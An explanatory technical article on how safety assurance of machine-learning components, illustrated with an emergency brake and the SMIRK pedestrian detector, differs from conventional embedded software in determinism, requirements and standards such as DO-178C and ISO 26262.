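# How assuring machine-learning systems differs from assuring conventional embedded software: determinism, requirements and bug fixing

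## How conventional embedded software is assured, and what a learned component changes

Embedded software is software built into a physical product, such as a brake controller or an autopilot, that reads sensors and drives actuators. Because its errors can injure people, its makers must show that it is safe before they sell it. Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence in its safety. Certification is a further step, in which an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formally accepts that the product meets the applicable rules.

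Over several decades, engineers settled on a common routine for assuring embedded software. They write down what the software must do, write code that does it, and test the code against those requirements. Learned components, such as those carmakers use to find pedestrians in camera images, disrupt this routine because their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. They fit the routine badly in some places and surprisingly well in others.

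### The V-model and the standards built on it

Engineers usually draw this process as a letter V. The left arm runs down from requirements for the whole product, through the design of its subsystems, to the specification of individual software modules. (A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system or component must do.) The code sits at the bottom. The right arm runs back up through the tests, each matched to a stage on the left. Unit tests check a module against its specification, integration tests check that the modules work together as designed, and acceptance tests check the finished product against the original requirements. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks that the developers built the system to its specification, from validation, which checks that they built the right system.

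The V-model depends on traceability, meaning documented links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it, and back again. Tracing from requirements to code and tests shows that the developers left nothing out, and tracing back shows that every piece of code serves a requirement. Code without a requirement is a problem even if it seems harmless, because nobody has analysed what it might do.

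The main software standard for aircraft is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA issued in December 2011 and whose European equivalent is ED-12C. It isn't a law, and the FAA circular that recognises it, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes it as one acceptable way to comply but not the only one. A developer who follows DO-178C has to meet every objective for the software's level and keep the evidence. The level, or design assurance level (DAL), depends on how bad a failure could be. Levels range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. By the usual count, a developer must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Some of the difference lies in structural coverage, a measure of how much of the program's internal structure the tests have exercised.

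Cars have ISO 26262, which is derived from the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508. Part 6 covers software and follows the V explicitly. The standard's scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), runs the other way, from A (lowest) to D (highest), with a class below A for parts that need only ordinary quality management. Developers set the level by considering how severe the injury could be, how often the dangerous situation comes up and how well a driver could control it.

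That last factor, controllability, can give odd-looking results. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) analysed two hazards of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake they had built for a driving simulator. Missing a pedestrian was the more severe hazard, but they rated it highly controllable because the driver can still brake. Braking for a pedestrian who isn't there was somewhat less severe, but the driver could do almost nothing about it.

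The hazard's level carries over to the safety goal and then to the requirements, and it determines which techniques the developer should use. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counted 75 software techniques in the standard's first edition. One of them is independent parallel redundancy (running separate channels side by side). The standard made no recommendation for or against it at levels A and B, recommended it at C, and highly recommended it at D.

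### Why the standards grade the process

Assessors judge conventional embedded software by how carefully people made it, whereas they can test a steel beam by loading it. Mechanical parts wear out and electronic parts fail at random, so an engineer can measure a failure rate over many specimens and add a spare where the rate is too high. Software doesn't wear out. If a program fails after ten years, the fault was in the code or the requirement from the first day, but no input had triggered it until then. Every other copy has the same fault, so a second computer running the same program gives no protection against it.

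Software faults are design faults, so the obvious remedy is to take more care in the design. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, took the same view in its reply to an industry comment on a 2016 rule proposal. It explained that, for development errors, it translates a safety objective such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process.

Testing alone can't supply that confidence. In aviation, "extremely improbable" means roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. For cars the numbers are smaller but still discouraging. New York's taxis had seven critical crashes in 2015 over an estimated 941 million miles, or one per 134 million miles. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner of Edge Case Research used these figures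 to calculate that a driverless fleet would have to cover 617 million test miles without a critical crash to show with 99% confidence that it was at least as good. If the software changed during testing, the miles already driven might no longer count.

Process rigour is still a proxy for reliability. No formula derives a failure rate of one per billion hours from meeting 71 objectives. The link between the two rests on engineering judgement and the good service record of software that people wrote line by line.

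### An emergency brake written as rules

Automatic emergency braking makes a good running example because it needs both kinds of software. Take the written part first. Suppose the requirement is this (the numbers are illustrative):

*The system shall command full braking when the sensors have confirmed an obstacle, the time to collision is below 1.4 seconds and the driver is not accelerating hard.*

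Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, assuming that speed stays constant. With a pedestrian 14 m ahead and the car closing at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h), the time to collision is 14 / 12 = 1.17 seconds. That is below 1.4 seconds, so the car brakes if the other two conditions hold.

The choice of 1.4 seconds can also be justified. A car on dry asphalt can slow at about 8 m/s², so from 12 m/s it needs 12² / (2 × 8) = 9 m to stop. At a time to collision of 1.4 seconds the pedestrian is 16.8 m away, which leaves 7.8 m, or 0.65 seconds of travel, for the brakes to build up pressure. An engineer can document this arithmetic and a reviewer can check it, so the requirement can be traced to a safety goal (do not hit the pedestrian).

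It also traces downwards, to a line of code:

`if (obstacle_confirmed && ttc_s < 1.4 && !driver_accelerating_hard) command_full_braking();`

And from there to tests:

| Obstacle confirmed | Distance | Closing speed | Time to collision | Driver accelerating hard | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14 m | 12 m/s | 1.17 s | No | Brake |
| Yes | 16.9 m | 12 m/s | 1.41 s | No | Do not brake |
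| Yes | 14 m | 12 m/s | 1.17 s | Yes | Do not brake |
| No | 14 m | 12 m/s | 1.17 s | No | Do not brake |

The second test uses a value just beyond the threshold, where programmers tend to make mistakes such as writing 14 for 1.4 or using the wrong inequality sign. The third and fourth tests each switch off one condition. A real project would also have to define "hard", perhaps as a pedal position, before anyone could test it. Still, someone unfamiliar with the project could read the requirement, the code and the table in a few minutes and decide whether they match.

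### A pedestrian detector trained from examples

The code above takes `obstacle_confirmed` as given. To detect a pedestrian, the software has to determine whether a camera image contains a person, and nobody knows how to write rules over pixels that do this. So developers train a detector. SMIRK is a useful example to follow because Borg and colleagues published the whole system and its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

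To create data for training, the team put eight simulated human figures through 616 scenarios each, 4,928 in total, varying the figures' speed, direction and position. They added 100 scenarios in which spheres, cubes and other plain shapes crossed the road. The simulated camera took ten images a second, and the full dataset was about 185 GB. The operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system has to work, was deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

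Each image needs a label giving the correct answer. Here the label is a rectangle around the pedestrian, stored as five numbers: one for the class of object, two for the rectangle's centre and two for its width and height. A script could produce the rectangles because the simulator held each figure's position. With real footage, people usually have to draw them, and the National Academies warn that a missing or badly placed rectangle can damage the detector's performance.

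The detector is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an image's pixels into proposed rectangles, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The output depends on the network's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. SMIRK's detector, an off-the-shelf design called YOLOv5s, has about 7.5 million weights. Before training, they are meaningless, so the first rectangles the network proposes are nonsense.

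A formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is. For the question "is this a pedestrian?", SMIRK's developers used a standard one, binary cross-entropy. If the label is y (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the network's confidence is p, then

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Say there is a pedestrian, so y = 1. A confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a confidence of 0.2 gives 1.61. The training program works out, for every weight, whether nudging it up or down would reduce the loss, and moves each one a small step in the better direction:

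new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight).

Then it does the same with the next few images. Borg and colleagues fed in eight images at a time and went through the training set ten times. No one chose a weight by hand or decided what it should represent.

After training, the model is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while it is in service. SMIRK's frozen model fits in a file of about 14 MB. Running the model on new images is called inference. It applies fixed arithmetic to a camera image and outputs a rectangle with a confidence. The developers must still set the confidence above which a rectangle counts as a pedestrian. They chose 0.448 because, on 27,843 images held back from training, that value kept false alarms within the limit they had set, with some margin. A programmer could type this threshold into the code just like the 1.4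 seconds, but the threshold is justified by a count of mistakes on a particular set of images, whereas the 1.4 seconds was justified by a stopping distance.

### Deduction and induction

Because the rule is written down, anyone who accepts the requirement and can read the code can deduce what the car will do in cases nobody has tested. At 12 m/s, with the other conditions met, it brakes at every distance below 16.8 m, and nobody needs to test 13.2 m and 13.3 m separately to know this.

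The detector relies on induction, a step from examples to cases not among them, and that step can be large. SMIRK's developers trained the detector on three of the eight figures: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. For the final check they used three others, including a construction worker and a child. An engineer cannot derive from 7.5 million weights fitted to three adults that the detector will find a child, so the team had to run it on the images and count the detections. Even a perfect count would cover only one simulated child, and extending the result to any other child would again require induction.

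According to the National Academies, the data specify a learned component's correct behaviour, and that specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the component behaving smoothly, so that an input between known examples gets an answer between theirs. This often happens, but it is hard to guarantee for some learning methods, and it is hard to define what lies "between" two photographs.

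Conventional software also relies on plenty of induction, which limits the contrast. Deduction shows only that the code follows from the requirement, and the requirement may be wrong. The 1.4-second figure assumed dry asphalt. On ice, where a car might manage 2 m/s², it needs 36 m to stop from 12 m/s, so braking at 16.8 m comes far too late, yet all four tests in the table would still pass. The 8 m/s² was itself an induction from measurements of particular cars and roads. Most of the induction in conventional software is in the requirements, written in sentences and numbers that a reviewer can dispute, whereas in the detector it is in the weights, where a reviewer has very little to read.

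### Who set out the mismatch

Koopman and Wagner gave the best-known account of the problem by examining where the V-model breaks down for driverless cars. They named five challenge areas: a driver out of the loop, complex requirements, non-deterministic algorithms, inductive learning, and the need to keep operating safely after a failure. Their strongest point was about complex requirements and inductive learning. The V-model traces requirements to tests, and in a learned system the training data serve as the requirements in practice, so an unusual case missing from the data is something like a missing requirement. The other three areas have less to do with learning. A driverless car has nobody to take over, however its software was made, and their example of a non-deterministic algorithm was a route planner that generates random candidate paths. A programmer can write such a planner by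 hand.

Salay and colleagues cite earlier proposals for assuring neural networks, and credit Spanfelner and co-workers with observing that ISO 26262 assumes fully specified behaviour on the left arm of the V. Their own review found that some of the standard's techniques still apply to learned components. Boundary-value testing works unchanged because the tester needs only inputs and outputs, but a rule against using one variable name for two things has no meaning for a trained model.

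In April 2021, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, published a Statement of Concerns about machine learning in aviation, numbered AIR6988 and ER-022. Its official scope, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), was to check whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with the way people develop machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide deck the committee later presented to the FAA, describes three differences. Developers engineer machine-learning systems from data rather than from stated knowledge. Humans cannot directly understand a model's complex design, whereas people make conventional designs for other people to audit. And unlike source code, the low-level design that training produces does not trace directly to functional needs.

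Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, all from aerospace companies, draw a longer list of concerns from the same document in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025). The list includes whether the training data are sufficient, how to limit unintended behaviour and, more practically, how to connect a component with a statistical error rate to conventional systems designed without one.

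### Both kinds in one product

That connection matters because almost every real product combines both kinds of software. In SMIRK, ordinary Python code computes the time to collision from the radar, passes images around and commands the brakes. More hand-written code applies sanity checks, such as the rule that pedestrians stay on the ground. The only trained parts are the pedestrian detector and a second network that flags images unlike the training data. The aviation committee, which has since been drafting a standard for learned components, makes a similar division. It treats the trained model and the data processing around it as one unit, and leaves the conventional software beside it to the existing standards.

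A team can therefore assure much of the product by conventional methods, but the conventional code and the learned component still meet in one line of code. Suppose a child steps out 14 m ahead of a car closing at 12 m/s, and the detector returns a confidence of 0.31, below its threshold of 0.448. The variable `obstacle_confirmed` stays false and the car does not brake. This is the last row of the table, and the code has met its requirement. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, and nothing has malfunctioned here. For this reason, carmakers also work to ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough.

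## Determinism: what it means and whether learned components lack it

The detector will give 0.31 every time an engineer runs it on that image of the child, as long as the hardware and software stay the same. This doesn't fit the common argument that testing cannot certify learned components because they are non-deterministic and certification relies on tests with repeatable results. Zietsman (2026) makes a version of this argument about DO-178C in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. Bezzecchi and colleagues agree that aviation standards depend on "deterministic testing", but they call the outputs of machine learning "neither random nor unpredictable".

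Part of the disagreement arises because engineers use "determinism" for at least four properties. Repeatability means that the same input gives the same output every time on the same machine. Bit-identical results across machines are a stricter requirement, because different chips must agree to the last binary digit. Bounded execution time means that the answer always arrives within a fixed limit. At ten images a second, SMIRK's detector has a tenth of a second for each image, during which a car at 12 m/s travels 1.2 m. Predictability means that similar inputs give similar outputs, and that a person can foresee those outputs without running the program.

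A system can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, the checksum that a computer calculates to detect a corrupted file is repeatable, but changing one letter in the file gives a completely different checksum that nobody can guess in advance.

### A frozen model repeats itself

Zietsman gives two reasons for calling a neural network non-deterministic. The first is that its behaviour does not follow directly from its requirements. This is true and matters a great deal for traceability, but it does not affect whether the network gives the same output each time it receives the same input. The second is sampling. A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software around it then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A pedestrian detector does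 only fixed arithmetic and has no sampling step.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes code that multiplies two random 2,048 by 2,048 matrices on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large networks. The code repeats the multiplication 1,000 times, and every result exactly equals the first. Since inference is mostly matrix multiplication, this is good evidence that a frozen model can be repeatable even on a chip with thousands of arithmetic units working at once.

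"The same input" has to include everything that reaches the model, though. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that one language model's standard prompt contained the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6% of the prompts to give different outputs. The differences looked like a hardware effect until they held the date constant.

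### The order of addition

Real variation in inference starts with rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Here are the same three numbers added in two ways:

(−10¹⁶ + 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

−10¹⁶ + (10¹⁶ + 1) = −10¹⁶ + 10¹⁶ = 0

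In the second line, the sum in brackets should be 10,000,000,000,000,001. But double-precision numbers of that size are 2 apart, so the computer rounds the sum and the 1 disappears. The rounding is deterministic, so the second line gives 0 every time. A program's result becomes unrepeatable only if the order of addition changes between runs.

The errors are usually much smaller than in this example. Thinking Machines Lab added up eight numbers whose true sum is zero 10,000 times, shuffling them each time, and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

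Each value inside a network is a sum of many products, and a GPU may divide such a sum among its cores. If each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. The lab found that inference in a language model normally involves no such race, because programmers have learned to combine the partial sums in a fixed order with little loss of speed. The race is therefore not the usual reason that chatbots' answers vary, although people often blame it.

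Chatbot answers vary even when the software always takes the most probable token. The lab traced this to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The number of requests in the batch determines how the GPU divides up each sum, so the same question may get different answers at busy and quiet times. The server would give exactly the same answer if all the other requests were the same too. An emergency braking system that processes one camera image at a time always has a batch of one, so its developers can rule this effect out.

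### Different chips

Getting the same output is harder when a model moves to another type of chip, because the chip maker's software may add numbers in a different order on each type. Cooper and colleagues ran the same language models with the same prompts on three types of Nvidia GPU, always taking the most probable token. Depending on the model and the set of problems, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems.

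They then wrote replacement code that fixes the order of addition for the networks' linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. With this code, the three chips agreed to the last bit in all seven test calculations. The one remaining discrepancy in the full models came from a part of the network that they hadn't rewritten, whose output differed by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ on one chip. In one set of problems, this changed a single token out of 381,426, where the two best candidates were practically tied.

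Their analysis of near-ties applies to any component that makes a decision from a number. They found that increasing precision tenfold cuts the number of changed tokens tenfold, but never to zero. SMIRK's detector has the same weakness at its threshold of 0.448. If one chip computes a confidence of 0.44800001 and another computes 0.44799999, only the car with the first chip brakes. Such cases should be very rare, but more precision can't eliminate them.

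Fixing the order slows the computation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem", and reports that the overhead of the lab's method fell from about 61.5% to 34% when another team integrated it into its own software. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a worse case, in which throughput fell by 56% because one request out of eleven needed a repeatable answer and the server had to run the whole batch through the slower code. *Vosti* (2026) points out that, besides controlling the arithmetic, a server's scheduler and cache have to supply the same data in the same form. These problems mostly affect shared servers. A braking computer with one chip, one camera and one frozen network has far fewer sources of variation to control.

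### Training the same network twice

Randomness enters during training. The weights usually start as random numbers, the program shuffles the training images, and it often crops or flips them at random. A number called the seed controls all these choices, so a developer who changes the seed gets a different network from the same data and code.

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, measured how much trained networks differ when only the seed changes. They ran each of 186 experiments 100 times, with a different seed each time. The table shows some of their results for image classification, where the network names what is in a picture. The spread is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the 100 networks.

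| Network | Images | Average accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | 91.2% | 1.2 points |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 67.9% | 6.6 points |
| ResNet101 | Oxford Flowers | 81.0% | 9.0 points |
| ViT-B, from random weights | Oxford Flowers | 63.7% | 6.2 points |
| ViT-B, from already trained weights | Oxford Flowers | 99.6% | 0.9 points |

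The last two rows suggest that a practical remedy is to start from a network already trained on other images. Longer training also helped in some cases. ResNet20's spread fell from 11 points after ten passes through the data to 1.2 after 200.

Fixing the seed doesn't always make training repeatable, because the GPU may still add numbers in a different order each time. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) found a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.02 with fixed seeds, against 0.027 with different ones, so arithmetic alone accounted for most of the variation. Developers can now switch on settings that force a fixed order. Coakley and Gundersen used these settings and got matching accuracy on different machines of the same type, although they checked only a single pass through the data. They also cite work by Pham and colleagues in which hardware and software effects changed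 overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. The single-class figure is more worrying for safety, because the class might be children.

It is less clear how much of this spread reflects real differences in quality. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and different seeds. The highest scorer beat the lowest by 1.4 points. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the best network on one half was no better than average on the other. He estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the networks' accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. By this estimate, a company that trains 100 networks and ships the top scorer has mostly selected for luck. Coakley and Gundersen also used finite test sets, so the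 same kind of luck probably explains part of their spreads.

Yet Jordan's nearly equal networks made different mistakes. For example, 36.2% of them classified one test picture correctly and the rest got it wrong. Accuracy also varied more between networks on unfamiliar material. For a thousand networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object.

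Training variance doesn't make the shipped product random. Two teams of programmers given the same requirements would also write different programs, and a certifying authority approves one specific program. But training variance does weaken the case for relying on process. Following the same careful procedure twice can produce two detectors that give different results for the same child, so the evidence has to come from the frozen model that will be in the car. That evidence doesn't automatically carry over to a retrained model.

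### Showing that the deployed model is the trained one

Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller computer in the vehicle or aircraft. The number format, the order of operations and the chip may all change, so someone has to show that the deployed model still computes what the trained one did. Aviation engineers call this property semantics preservation.

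The strictest version is bit-accurate replication, in which both models give exactly equal outputs. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, consider this very costly, because the developer would have to reproduce every rounding step of the training software. They propose an error budget instead. For any one input,

|truth − deployed output| ≤ |truth − trained output| + |trained output − deployed output|.

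If the trained model's worst error is 0.55 and the requirement allows 1.0, the deployed model's output can differ from the trained model's by up to 0.45 and still comply.

These figures come from one of their cases, a network that estimates an aircraft's weight from 20 measurements. They calculated a similar allowance for each of eight accuracy measures and kept the tightest, 0.008. Then they ran the network on an embedded processor and compared its outputs with the original's on 4,288 samples. The largest difference was 0.0000007, roughly ten thousand times smaller than the allowance. In simulations of coarser number formats, a 16-bit floating-point format with 11 binary digits of precision passed with a difference of 0.003, but one with 8 digits failed with a difference of 0.02.

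This result is persuasive for an estimator, whose output can be slightly off without harm, but a detector has a threshold, so a tiny difference can flip its decision. For classifiers, Valot and colleagues suggest shifting the scores by the largest permitted difference and counting how many answers change. Their comparison also covers only the samples they ran, so a larger deviation could occur on another input. They leave it to future research to prove that this cannot happen.

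### Execution time

A standard frozen neural network has a rarely mentioned timing advantage over ordinary code, because it performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, whether the road is empty or a child is crossing it. Ordinary code branches and loops, so it can take much longer on some inputs than on others, and engineers have to find the slowest path.

The timing difficulties come from the hardware and code around the network. Fetching millions of weights from memory takes longer when other programs are using the same memory, and chip makers don't always publish how a GPU schedules its work. A detector like SMIRK's also proposes many overlapping rectangles, and the ordinary code that sorts through them takes longer when there are more of them, unless the developer sets a maximum.

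Simpler hardware helps with some of this. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues describe software that translates a network into instructions for a small accelerator chip, using a static plan intended to make execution time more predictable. They demonstrated it only in simulation, on a very small network called LeNet-5, which is still some way from guaranteeing a time limit in an aircraft. The chip also avoids the floating-point problem because it multiplies 8-bit whole numbers and adds the results as 32-bit whole numbers, which give the same total in any order provided the total fits.

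### Conventional code can be hard to repeat too

A complete embedded program often isn't deterministic, although the usual argument assumes that conventional software is. A single function such as the braking rule is deterministic, but the whole program responds to interrupts, which are signals that make the processor pause its current work to handle something urgent, such as a new radar reading. An interrupt can arrive between almost any two instructions.

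Suppose the radar software stores a distance and then a closing speed, and the braking software reads both. The last reading was of a car 30 m ahead, closing at 6 m/s. The new reading is of a pedestrian 14 m ahead, closing at 12 m/s. Normally the braking software computes 14 / 12 = 1.17 seconds to impact and brakes. But if it runs after the new distance is stored and before the new speed is, it computes 14 / 6 = 2.33 seconds and does not brake until the next cycle. The gap between storing the two values might last a millionth of a second. All four tests from the earlier table would pass, and the fault might appear once in months of driving and never be reproduced on the test bench.

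Engineers can prevent this by making the program pass both values together or run its tasks in a fixed sequence. So developers have to build determinism into conventional software, and sometimes they fail. Valot and colleagues note that even ordinary C arithmetic can give slightly different results depending on whether the compiler keeps an intermediate value in a high-precision register or writes it to memory, where the processor rounds it. Programmers can also add randomness on purpose, as in Koopman and Wagner's route planner. In a product like SMIRK, the frozen network's results may well be easier to reproduce than those of the hand-written code that feeds it.

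### What repeatability gives a tester

When a system is repeatable, each test case needs only one run. If the car fails to brake, the engineer can replay the same input as often as necessary while looking for the cause. If a test passes before a software change and fails after it, the change caused the failure. An investigator can also feed a crashed car's recorded images to an identical computer and see what the detector returned. *DiFR* (2025) describes a similar benefit for anyone checking whether a company ran the model it claims to have run, since they can run the model once themselves and test whether the outputs are exactly equal.

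Statistical testing is still possible without repeatability, but it takes more runs. Suppose an intermittent fault like the radar one strikes at random. A single pass then means little, but about 300 passes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the fault strikes in fewer than 1% of runs under those conditions. The claim that certification needs identical results every time is therefore too strong, even for a component that really is random.

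These benefits are the same for the braking rule and the frozen detector. However, they apply only to inputs that someone has already run, and in service the detector will process new images.

### Between the tested points

The detector does lack something here, as a simplified calculation shows. A hypothetical detector multiplies each of 100,000 pixel brightnesses by a weight of either +0.000002 or −0.000002, then adds the results and a constant to get a score s. It converts s into a confidence with the standard formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). For a certain image of a pedestrian, the score is −0.16, which gives a confidence of 0.46. That is above the threshold of 0.448, so the car brakes.

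Suppose every pixel now changes by one brightness level out of 256, darker if its weight is positive and brighter otherwise. The difference would be invisible to the eye. Each change lowers the score by only 0.000002, but all 100,000 together lower it by 0.2. The new score of −0.36 gives a confidence of 0.41, and the car does not brake. Rerunning the calculation on either image would give the same result for that image every time.

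If the same one-level changes went up or down at random, they would almost cancel out, and the confidence would typically move by about 0.0002. A tester who tried random noise on this image would wrongly conclude that the detector was stable. A real network has many layers of such sums, which can dampen or amplify a disturbance, so the effect is harder to calculate than in this example.

The written rule also has a sudden jump, but anyone can calculate where it is (16.8 m at 12 m/s), and a tester can place one test on either side. The detector's boundary between braking and not braking runs through a space with one dimension for every pixel, and nobody can draw it or list the places where it comes close to an ordinary street scene. So "neither random nor unpredictable" is only half right. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a model responds consistently to similar inputs. This is often true,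 but a developer can't assume it for any particular pair of similar images.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for a model's sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and to show that the deployed system meets them. In the simplified detector, the score has the same sensitivity everywhere, at most 0.2 for a change of one brightness level. In a real network, sensitivity varies from image to image, so low sensitivity on one picture of a pedestrian is little evidence of low sensitivity on the next.

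## Requirements: what can and cannot be specified for a learned function

An engineer can write down and check a limit on sensitivity, but it is much harder to write a checkable requirement for the detector's main job, detecting pedestrians.

### Trying to write the rule

Each image from SMIRK's camera has about 361,000 pixels (752 × 480). A conventional specification for the detector would be a rule that correctly determines from those pixels, in every case, whether the image shows a pedestrian.

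Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try out a rule for identifying pedestrians: an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing up. Most things that fit this description are pedestrians, but so do mannequins and life-size photographs on bus shelters. Many pedestrians don't fit it, such as someone whose costume hides their torso. Salay and Czarnecki mention a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind another object.

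A programmer could patch the rule, but the patches also have exceptions. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that nothing in a shop window should count, because it may be a mannequin. That would also exclude a woman walking past the shop, since she appears inside the window frame in a flat image. Requiring the object to move would exclude posters, but also anyone standing still in the road. Salay and Czarnecki also require a pedestrian to be under 8 feet (2.4 m) tall, which is nearly always true but would exclude a street performer on tall stilts.

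Worse, the rule refers to legs and heads, but the computer has only pixels. Someone would have to write another rule for "leg", which is no easier. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Writing such rules becomes hopeless for distant people, who cover very few pixels. In SMIRK's camera, which has a 45-degree field of view, a child 1.1 m tall and 80 m away is about 12 pixels high, with a head about two pixels across.

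Requirements for image recognition are hard to word, even before anyone tries to relate them to pixels. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as a person going on foot. This excludes wheelchair users, so the specification has to refer to persons instead, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which adds little. The white paper acknowledges that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It matters more in image recognition because the gap between the word and the data is so wide.

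That is why developers use learning here. Koopman says in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* that with machine learning, "you don't know how to write the requirements".

### From a missing specification to a missing certificate

One argument against certifying learned components at all is that nobody can write a complete specification for a task such as recognising pedestrians. Without one, there is nothing to verify a pedestrian detector against. Standards such as ISO 26262 require verification, so the detector cannot get a conventional certificate.

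A pedestrian detector can't be fully specified in terms of pixels, but it can be specified more abstractly. As Salay and colleagues point out, "identify pedestrians" is a complete, if abstract, requirement, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. Testers can also check it, since almost anyone can look at an image and judge whether the detector's rectangle is right. But nobody has a rule that gives the right answer for images no person has looked at. This is a serious loss, because the braking rule covered every distance below 16.8 m at once, whereas people have to judge images one at a time and may disagree about a child 12 pixels high.

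Sometimes engineers can avoid the problem by choosing a function that is easier to define. Salay and Czarnecki's example is "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which a programmer can implement with radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). This function covers every pedestrian, including those in wheelchairs and dinosaur costumes, but it also makes the car brake for an empty cardboard box. If the car is bound to hit one of two obstacles, the software still has to identify which one is a person. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to consider this option first and allow learning only where an ordinary program would not be acceptable.

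They also estimated how many of ISO 26262's checking methods still apply, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. If a component has no specification but people can read its design, about half of the verification methods (such as reviews and code analysis) and half of the testing methods still apply. If it has a specification but nobody can read its design, 97% of the testing methods but only 26% of the verification methods apply. A pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable design, so at most about half of the testing methods and a quarter of the verification methods remain, far less than an assessor would want.

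The conclusion about the certificate holds only for the standard's present wording. Salay and Czarnecki propose new wording that would require developers to supply the strongest possible partial specification and a specification of the data.

### What developers can write

A partial specification rules out some wrong answers without determining the right answer for every image. The 8-foot limit and SMIRK's check that pedestrians stay on the ground are both examples. Such a specification applies to every possible image, including those nobody has collected. Developers can use it to catch bad labels, test the trained model, or reject an implausible detection while the car is driving.

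Other partial specifications describe changes that should make no difference. If F is the detector and g is a change to the image, such as shifting everything one pixel to the right, the requirement is

F(g(image)) = F(image).

A tester can check this without a label by running the detector on both images and comparing the answers. The requirement needs limits, because no camera-based detector can find a pedestrian in total darkness. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) therefore includes the limits in the task, requiring the detector to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 m from the crossing, under every condition on a defined list.

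Developers can also set a detection rate for each condition. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, give an invented example for a classifier that tells pedestrians from vehicles:

| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians classified correctly | Vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
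| Rainy day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The rates for pedestrians are higher by day because more people are about. If pedestrians are spread over the four conditions in the same proportions as the data, these figures average 88%, but a single requirement of 88% overall would be much weaker. A classifier that recognised 96% of pedestrians in fine weather and 70% in rain would meet it, since 0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 70 = 88.2%. The National Academies see such uneven accuracy as a general weakness of learned components, because training tends to sacrifice accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. Their finding 3-8 is that a component can meet safety-critical standards only if it keeps a verified level of accuracy throughout its operating conditions.

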